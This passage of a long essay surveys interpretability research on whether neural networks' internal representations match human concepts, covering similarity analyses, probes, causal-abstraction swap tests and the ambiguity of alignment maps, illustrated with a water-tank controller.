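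Other features also influence behaviour. The best-known is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic's researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model fixated on the bridge when the researchers strengthened the feature. A coincidental match between the label and the texts would not explain this effect.

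A feature can control a behaviour without being the model's only representation of the concept. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction that makes language models more or less likely to refuse a request. They point out that a model may represent refusal in several layers and components, and that other structures with the same influence may remain undiscovered. Hu and colleagues suggest that edits to a single direction are often incomplete or have side effects because the direction covers part of the target concept and parts of others.

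As Leask and colleagues note, researchers reported in 2022 that a network trained only to predict the next move in Othello represents the state of the board. In 2023, linear probes recovered the board state far better when the pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours" than when they were labeled "black" and "white".

A linear probe cannot compute a stone's colour from whose stone it is and whose turn it is, even though these two facts determine the colour. Let $m$ be 1 if the stone belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The stone is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe would compute $am + bt + c$ and classify the stone as black if the result was positive. To be right in both black cases, it needs $a + b + c > 0$ and $-a - b + c > 0$, and adding these gives $c > 0$. The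 two white cases give $c < 0$ in the same way, so no choice of weights works.

The network had a simple representation of the board, based on a pair of human concepts that suit a player better than a spectator. A researcher who had tested only "black" and "white" might have concluded that it had none. Failing to find a unit for an operator's concept may therefore mean only that the machine divides up the task differently. The comparison with HowNet has the same limitation because it tests a fixed list of human concepts.

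### Concepts built from parts

All of these searches assume that any concept the network has corresponds to a direction or a set of directions that researchers can list. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks also represent symbolic structures, in which the same elements can fill different positions. A plain sum of concept vectors can't represent these structures, because adding the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same result for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

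An operator meets the same problem with two valves. The sum of "open", "shut", "valve A" and "valve B" is the same whichever valve is open. McCoy and colleagues adopt a solution that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, proposed in 1990. Each element, or filler, has a vector $f$, and each position, or role, has a vector $r$. Their tensor product $f \otimes r$ is a table of every entry of $f$ multiplied by every entry of $r$. Let "open" be (1, 0) and "shut" (0, 1), and let valve A be (1, 0) and valve B (0, 1). Then

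$$\text{A open, B shut} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{A shut, B open} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A final step stretches and rotates the table into a list of activations, so the full formula is $W(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i) + b$.

To test whether networks work this way, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and checked whether the network behaved as before. One test used ten small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters without error. Others used seven large language models, and the most detailed work was on GPT-OSS-20b in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The networks' behaviour changed little or not at all.

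They also edited the structure by moving "clever" from one position to another in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject still worked on sentences in which it was. That is hard to explain if the network has a separate unit for every pairing of a word with a position. With 1,000 words and 10 positions, it would need 10,000 such units, whereas the formula needs only 1,010 vectors.

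This is the best evidence that networks contain something like human symbols, but it comes from tasks that people already describe in symbols, and researchers must propose the roles before fitting the formula. The roles are less clear for a vague judgement such as "nearly full, keep an eye on it".

If McCoy and colleagues are right, a human concept that doesn't match a single feature can still match part of a formula. "Open" would have no single direction in the activation space, because the direction would depend on which valve was open. A sparse autoencoder might list "valve A open" and "valve B open" as two unrelated features. But someone who knew the formula could calculate the direction for any valve, including one that was never open during training.

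## Whether human and machine concepts are organised alike

A machine may have no single unit for "dog" and still represent dogs as close to wolves and far from cars, as people do. The third premise requires a mapping to preserve relations, and researchers have measured one such relation, similarity, on a large scale. Networks sort things into much the same groups as people do, but often differ from people in how the groups relate to one another and which members are typical. How closely the two match also depends on how researchers measure similarity.

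### A dispute about state spaces

In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a space with one dimension for each neuron, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. In one of his examples, a few dimensions of neural activity are enough to place orange between red and yellow, as people do.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that treating concepts as positions in a space of neural activity gives no way to tell whether two people share a concept, because no two brains have the same neurons. If a network with two neurons places "dog" at (0.2, 0.9), a network with three neurons has no position that counts as the same one. Even when the numbers of neurons match, positions are comparable only if the axes stand for the same properties, and the theory was supposed to explain what makes two things stand for the same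 property.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 by comparing distances instead of positions. A distance is one number however many dimensions the space has, so this avoids Fodor and Lepore's mismatch. Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to classify colours, varying the number of neurons and the numerical code for the input. For each network, they listed the distances between its activations for every pair of colours. These lists correlated strongly, even between networks of different sizes.

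The reply does not settle what the positions represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance, meaning how measurements vary together, cannot solve the "disjunction problem". Suppose a state responds to horses and, on dark nights, to cows. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Every distance could be the same in two networks with this state, and both interpretations would still be possible.

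### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists use the same idea in representational similarity analysis, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. Researchers present the same items to two systems, list the distance between every pair of items in each system, and correlate the two lists.

| Pair | Human distance | Machine distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 2 |
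| dog–car | 5 | 10 |
| wolf–car | 6 | 12 |

Every machine distance is twice the human one, so the correlation is 1. The machine's activations might be (0, 0) for the wolf, (1.2, 1.6) for the dog and (7.2, 9.6) for the car, in which case neither neuron represents anything specific. They might also be (0, 0), (2, 0) and (12, 0), with the second neuron inactive. Both arrangements give the same distances, so the score can't show which neuron represents a concept.

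Scores can also be high despite real differences. Many studies correlate only the ranks of the distances. If the machine's distances were 9, 10 and 11, they would still be in the same order as the human distances, so the rank correlation would be 1, even though the machine would place dogs almost as far from wolves as from cars. Even the ordinary correlation would be 0.94. Three distances also fall into the same order by chance one time in six, which is why real studies use dozens or thousands of items.

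A perfect score also doesn't show what the two systems are tracking. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* that a system may represent a dog as closer to a cow than to a car because of animacy, naturalness, size or shape. The same problem arises with the tank controller that runs off a timer. Suppose that on ordinary mornings the tank is 25% full at 6:10, 50% at 6:20 and 100% at 6:40. The gaps between these times are proportional to the gaps between the water levels, so the controller's count of minutes would match the operator's idea of fullness perfectly. The two would no longer match on the first morning with double the water pressure, when the tank would be half full at 6:10. A score also can't show whether the valve depends on the state that matches.

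### Agreement at different levels of abstraction

People can't directly measure how similar concepts are in their own minds, so many studies use an odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, and researchers treat the remaining pair as the most similar. The widely used THINGS dataset has 4.7 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. For a neural network, researchers usually compute how similar its activations are for each pair of images, then treat the image left out of the most similar pair as its choice.

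Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, collected choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet and compared them with those of several image networks. The table shows how often the networks agreed with the majority of people, before and after retraining on human-like judgements. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Random guessing would score 33%.

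| Images in the triplet | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories, such as a lizard, a teapot and a lorry | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three from one category, such as three dogs | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks did well when two images came from the same category, which is close to what image classifiers learn to do. They did worst on how different categories relate. One classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. An operator who knew that this network could tell lizards from cabbages might wrongly assume that it also grouped lizards with other animals. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better image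 networks, but did worse than the retrained ones.

Muttenthaler and colleagues began the retraining with a "teacher" network called SigLIP. They fitted a linear transformation, which stretches, rotates and shifts the space of the network's activations, to bring its choices closer to those in THINGS. This raised its agreement with people from 44% to 62%, where the highest score any model could be expected to reach was about 67%. They then used the teacher's choices on 10 million triplets to retrain the other networks.

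SigLIP evidently already had most of the information it needed to choose as people do, but its distances gave that information the wrong weights. Whether its concepts and people's are "organised alike" therefore depends on whether researchers may transform its representation space before measuring it. If they may, the match is partly due to the transformation, which an operator would also need to read the network. The earlier *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a transformation fitted to one set of human judgements also improved agreement on two others, so it captures more than the quirks of one experiment. It also found that a network's training data and objective strongly affected its agreement with people, while its size and architecture had essentially no effect.

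### Similar choices from different dimensions

It is also hard to tell from a single score why two systems agree. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method that gives each object a weight on a few dozen dimensions, chosen so that the weights predict the odd-one-out choices. They found 68 dimensions in the human choices from THINGS and 70 in 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, an older image classifier.

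The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55, so either set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even similar-looking dimensions differed in what they covered. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh. Human dimensions mostly concerned what things are or what they are for, while the network's dimensions relied more on appearance or on a mixture of appearance and meaning. Four other networks had the same visual bias.

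Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network picked the same object but relied on different dimensions. An operator who saw only the choices would conclude that the network shared human concepts, and would be surprised by its choice when a new picture, such as an empty cage, had the right appearance but the wrong meaning.

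In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to two models that are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 received names and descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision received pictures. The researchers collected about 4.7 million choices from each model and derived 66 dimensions for each, the same number as an earlier study had found for people. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension.

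This is some of the best evidence for a one-to-one match, and Du and colleagues describe many of the dimensions as mapping strongly one to one. But a correlation of 0.4 means one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, and over a third of Gemini's dimensions had correlations weaker than that. Some dimensions also split or merged, much as features do in sparse autoencoders. People had one dimension for fluids, while Gemini had one for fluids and another for containers. People's separate dimensions for animals and for disgusting things merged into one for insects. Both models lacked human dimensions for particular colours, such as red and black.

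These dimensions come from the models' answers, so they may not describe the models' internal states. Du and colleagues checked this using 48 objects and two models whose activations they could inspect. Similarities based on answers correlated with similarities based on activations at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which takes both pictures and text. Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with human similarities at 0.70, and its activations at 0.42. Qwen2-VL's activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so a later part may be organised more like human concepts. Even so, humanlike answers are weak evidence that any particular layer of a model arranges concepts as a person does.

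The choice of layer matters for image networks too. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, matched people most closely at their final layer, while vision transformers trained on images with text did so in their middle layers.

### Categories and typical members

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. Most would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models share both human categories and these differences in typicality, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. They took each word's activations from more than 40 models, grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and compared the clusters with the human categories.

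The agreement was well above chance, averaging about 0.55 at each model's best layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models matched human judgements of typicality much less closely than they matched human categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with human ratings of typicality. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best correlated less with typicality than the input layer did. A mapping based on categories alone would therefore miss distinctions that people use, such as the difference between a typical valve fault and an unusual one.

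Shani and colleagues go further and argue that language models compress information aggressively while people preserve nuance. They score each way of grouping items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

where $I(X;C)$ is how many bits the group tells you about which item you have, and $D$ is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group. For example, eight items in two groups of four give 1 bit, because the group narrows eight possibilities to four. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters scored lower than human categories. But k-means picks clusters precisely to make $D$ small in the model's activation space. Human categories, which nobody formed with that space in mind, start at a disadvantage, so this result says little about how people compress information.

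The weak typicality results may also reflect how the researchers obtained the representations. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) took representations from models as they inferred a concept from its context. These representations predicted human judgements well and aligned closely with human brain activity. A model may therefore organise concepts in a more human-like way when it works on a suitable task than when it processes isolated words.

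Some differences between human and machine concepts probably come from the models' training data. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained on language matched people on features such as emotion but not on those tied to the senses and movement. A 2023 preprint of this work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, reported that GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and that the gains were associated with its training on images. This gap may therefore shrink as models learn from more kinds of data.

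### Similarity depends on context

All these comparisons assume that two things are a fixed distance apart, which is doubtful for how people judge similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky found in 1977 that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. No arrangement of points can reproduce this, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

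People's judgements also change with what else is in view. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with images of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A network with fixed distances pairs the cart with the canoe because both are vehicles, which makes the dog the odd one out. People who also saw a picture of a deer picked the canoe instead.

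Born and colleagues model this with a similarity that depends on the context $c$:

$$s_{ij \mid c} = x_i^\top A_c\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ represent the two images, and the matrix $A_c$ sets how much each property counts. Suppose the only properties are animal and vehicle, and the dog is (1, 0), the cart (0.6, 0.8) and the canoe (0, 1). If both properties count equally, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe. If the deer doubles the weight on "animal" and halves the weight on "vehicle", the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. This method predicted people's choices up to 15% more accurately than a model without context, and it improved predictions even for networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained.

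An operator's concepts probably shift in the same way. Someone filling a tank may group the pump with the valve, but group it with the alarm when checking the wiring. A fixed arrangement of machine states could match only one of these groupings, or an average of them.

There is evidence that people's average arrangement of concepts is fairly stable. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) built a three-dimensional arrangement of words from 3,600 human choices. The arrangement predicted 75% of new choices, as often as people agreed with one another. Summarising this work, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) reports that human conceptual structure stays consistent across cultures, while that of language models varies with the task. The human stability fits with the deer example, since random triplets average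 over many contexts. But the variation in language models makes a single mapping harder to find, because the machine's arrangement may change as well as the person's.

### Whether large models converge

If every capable system organised concepts the same way, nobody would need to build a mapping between human and machine concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Pictures and text both come from the same world, so a network trained on either should recover that world's structure. As networks learn more tasks, fewer representations can serve all of them, which should make the networks' representations more similar. The researchers suggested that brains face similar pressures.

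Huh and colleagues mainly measured the overlap between nearest neighbours. If a dog's three nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one network, and a wolf, a fox and a horse in another, the overlap is two-thirds. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks were more alike than those that did badly. Using Wikipedia images and their captions, the researchers also found that better language models matched vision models more closely, even when neither had trained on the other's kind of data.

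*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend comes from the measurements. Some popular measures compare the whole arrangement at once, and they give even unrelated representations a positive score. That score rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of test items, so larger networks look more alike whether or not they are. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers across two networks and report the best match. This gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by chance, since two 48-layer networks have 2,304 pairs of layers, compared with 144 for two 12-layer networks.

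Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that the picture of a dog might be paired with the caption for a car. They repeated the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. The convergence on whole-arrangement measures largely disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, such as the wolf and the dog, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The pattern resembles the results from image triplets, where networks identified members of the same category but placed the categories differently from people.

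*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a standard measure of how similarly they arrange their representations overall. Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the models' shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation also depends on the data run through the model, and that researchers still do not agree on what the models are supposed to be converging to.

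The best case for convergence concerns a small part of each network. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The networks shared a core set of dimensions, which were also the most similar to human brain activity. Fewer than ten of them were enough to preserve most of a network's similarity to the brain. This supports a common core between people and machines, but it also means a network can score high on similarity to the brain while nearly all its other dimensions have no known human counterpart.

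Models that organise concepts in the same way may still use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represented their inputs similarly but reasoned about them differently. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual systems detect the same edges, while the systems that plan and act on what they see differ widely between species.

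## Testing a mapping by intervention

Researchers test whether a network uses the states that match an operator's concepts by changing one of those states while the network runs and observing the output. The third premise requires this kind of test because an operator's mental model includes causes. If "nearly full" leads to "the valve shuts" in the operator's model, putting the matching unit into its "nearly full" state should shut the valve, even if the tank is empty. If a timer actually controls the valve, changing the unit will have no effect.

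These tests are stricter than comparisons of similarity, but a mapping can pass them and still misdescribe the network.

### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher proposes that it computes a + b and then adds c. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. According to the proposed algorithm, a + b is 3 in the first run and 9 in the second. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold this value from the second run into the first, then lets the first run finish. With 9 in place of 3, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network now outputs 12, the result matches the algorithm. If it still outputs 6, it probably doesn't use those activations. If it outputs 15, they probably carry information about all three numbers.

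Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. A single swap proves little, because a rival algorithm that computes b + c and then adds a could predict the same output. The rival's inner value in the second run is 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. If the second run uses 4, 5, 9 instead, the first algorithm still predicts 9 + 3 = 12, but the rival predicts 1 + 14 = 15.

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

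$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of swaps after which network and algorithm agree}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}$$

A perfect score is 100%. If the output is a yes or a no, guessing scores about 50%.

### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly describes what the network does, including what happens after interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

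$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function $\omega$ gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm and running that. A homomorphism has to satisfy the same kind of condition for ordinary transitions, and causal abstraction extends it to interventions.

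Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network that takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ represent the objects in the first pair. Both neurons output zero if these objects are the same, and exactly one outputs a positive value if they differ. The two neurons together therefore represent whether the first two objects are the same, although neither does so alone.

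In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers could not find groups of neurons that played this role in a network that had learned the task through training. But when they rotated the axes of the activation space, the results of swaps along the new axes matched the algorithm's. The network apparently had an internal state for each "same or different" judgement and used these states much as a person might. This is good support for the causal part of the third premise, but only for a task with two inner concepts that the researchers already knew to look for.

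The rotation is an example of an alignment map, the function that translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The map must be reversible so that researchers can translate the activations, swap one variable and translate back. In a common method called distributed alignment search, training adjusts the map until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then treat this agreement as evidence for the mapping, but if the map is flexible enough, training may produce the agreement even when the network does not implement the algorithm.

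### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem has no limit in principle. If researchers may use any alignment map, they can map any neural network perfectly onto any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. All possible texts form such a list.
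- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice but acknowledge that the second and third can fail. They prove that, ignoring rounding, language models of the usual design almost surely satisfy the second when their weights are random. The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it can't map a network that adds onto an algorithm that multiplies. But the theorem covers every algorithm that gives those answers, whatever concepts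 the algorithm uses internally.

The proof works because swaps can create combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. Suppose the adding network actually computes b + c first. An alignment map can still relabel its activations for 1, 2, 3 as "a + b is 3, and the input was 1, 2, 3", because the activations identify the input. After the swap, the label becomes "a + b is 9, and the input was 1, 2, 3", which describes no real run. The network's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which activations this impossible label should stand for, so the map can translate it into activations that make the network output 12. The third assumption guarantees that some exist. With a suitable choice for every impossible label, every swap succeeds. The network outputs 12 only because the person who built the map worked out that 9 + 3 is 12 and chose activations that produce it.

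### Random networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real networks. They began with the matching-pairs task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. The table compares three kinds of map for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results.

| Alignment map | Where it can find a variable | Agreement after swaps |
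|---|---|---|
| Identity | In particular neurons | Generally the lowest |
| Linear | Along any directions in activation space | Much lower in the third layer than earlier |
| Non-linear, up to ten layers deep | In curved or tangled arrangements too | Nearly perfect in all three layers |

The apparent location of a concept depends on the map. With the linear maps, the network appears to keep its two judgements separate in the early layers and merge them later, but this pattern does not appear with the non-linear maps. With the most complex map, even a network with random weights scored over 80%.

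One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object and does the rest of the task in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small to capture it, since the activations seem to identify the object. Training could find maps for the other algorithms, although Geiger and colleagues write as if this difficulty applied to the experiments in general.

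Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on a task about names. A text might say that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the model must continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. Replacing this variable's value with the value from a text where the giver is named in the other position should make the model wrongly name the giver.

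The Pythia models had 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two larger ones learned the task. With a non-linear map, however, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The two smaller models scored lower after training than with random weights.

These models fall outside the theorem because they can't do the task. The map probably succeeds because it can turn the activations from almost any swap into activations that produce the right name. In that case, the map supplies the skill that the model lacks. An operator who trusted the 100% score would wrongly believe that a random network keeps track of who gave away the mango.

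Sutter and colleagues note that their proof amounts to an extreme form of overfitting, yet their trained maps also worked on unseen test data. This is limited evidence that the maps found something real in random networks, because the new test sentences could contain names from the training set. When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a linear one. The random model's 100% score therefore probably depended on the names used in training. A swap test can separate a trained network from a random one, but only if the test inputs differ enough from the ones used to build the map.

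### Whether to allow only linear maps

Researchers could avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps. For the 410-million-parameter model, agreement under a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task and came close to 100% only after full training. This pattern is expected if the score measures something the network has learned.

But a linear map can miss information that the network stores in another way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol had its own direction, and its position in the sequence determined the length of the vector along that direction, so when a symbol appeared twice, both positions were stored along the same line. If a tank controller stored the water level similarly, a linear search might miss it, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the controller did not use the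 level.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who limit maps to linear functions assume in advance how the network stores information, but without that limit they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Researchers never settled a similar dispute about probes. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for the task about names but say they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have supplied some of the skill too.

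As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly and used in its computation. Allowing only linear maps may therefore miss little in practice, although researchers who mostly search with linear maps are unlikely to find counterexamples.

Linear maps can also produce false matches, which is a more serious problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when one direction in activation space separates the inputs and another, unrelated direction controls the output. Suppose a tank controller has two neurons. The first is 1 by day and −1 at night, and nothing later in the controller uses it. The second shuts the valve whenever it is positive. When the water is low, the activations are (−1, −0.5) at night and (1, −0.5) by day, so the valve stays open in both cases.

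A linear map can select the direction halfway between the two neurons, (0.71, 0.71). The reading along this direction is −1.06 at night and 0.35 by day, a difference of 1.41. Moving the daytime reading into the night run adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), to the activations. They become (0, 0.5), and the valve shuts. The swap makes daylight appear to shut the valve, although daylight has no effect on it in normal operation.

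The researchers call such a false match a parasite feature. They found one in Pythia-1B by testing an invented rule of grammar, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. English has no such rule, so training on English should not teach a model to follow it. Even so, when they used a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model favoured a singular or plural verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that such maps exist whenever the inputs are well enough separated, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

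### Rocks that run programs

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that, on a simple view of what it takes to run a program, any ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain basic kind. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all different. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the program requires.

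David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a program also specifies what would happen if it received different inputs or started in a different state. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. Chalmers required the program's state to have several parts, each with its own counterpart in the physical system. He also required these counterparts to affect one another as the program specifies. An ordinary rock doesn't meet these conditions.

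Geiger and colleagues read the theorem about alignment maps as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument. The maps in the theorem keep the algorithm's variables separate, and the network responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts. The maps therefore appear to meet Chalmers's demands and still match every network to every algorithm for its task.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because anyone with the map could use it to control the network. But they argue that some such matches explain little, since people usually want an explanation to predict unobserved cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs match when the objects are shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the objects within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows after learning to tell up from down.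 An alignment map assembled case by case gives no reason to expect success with arrows. Requiring an explanation to predict new cases suits operators, who mainly need to know what a controller will do in new conditions.

W. V. Quine raised a related problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since one is present whenever the other is. The linguist can't settle this by asking whether two gavagais are the same, because the word translated as "same" could also mean something else. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree.

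In Putnam's example, a mapping matches a system that has no relevant structure. Quine's speakers do have a language, but more than one translation of it works. An operator who reads a network through an alignment map could face Quine's problem even if the network has learned the task well and the map is simple.

### Several algorithms in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and to answer 1 if either holds.

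The researchers used swaps to test two candidate algorithms on their network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 159 mappings that scored 100%, including some for each algorithm. These mappings used only sets of neurons and didn't need the elaborate functions in the theorem.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the reverse order, first looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and then interpreting them. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible.

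As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of mappings, but only up to four tasks. The researchers couldn't exhaustively search a large network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

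Even after researchers settle on one algorithm, its location in the network may still be ambiguous. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given network and algorithm is not unique. The fourth premise, that the mapping is unique and stable, is therefore false as a general claim. A mapping could still be unique within a restricted class of maps, but researchers would have to show this for each network.

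Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. Physicists work well with two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An operator who only wants to predict a network's ordinary outputs could likewise use either algorithm for XOR.

The choice of algorithm does matter for repairs. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two water sensors reads "full", but it starts to sound when both do. Under the first algorithm, an engineer would look for a fault in the state for "both read full". The second algorithm has no such state, so the engineer would check the states for "only the first" and "only the second".

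*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which an explanation's intermediate values should be close to the network's activations at each step. This would rule out an explanation that gets the right answer through the wrong steps. But an algorithm's value is something like "carry the one", while an activation is a list of numbers. Researchers still need an alignment map to compare them, so the dispute over which maps to allow applies to this standard too.

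### How a language model adds

To add 36 and 59 on paper, most people add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the one, and then add 3, 5 and 1. An operator might expect any network that adds correctly to do the same.

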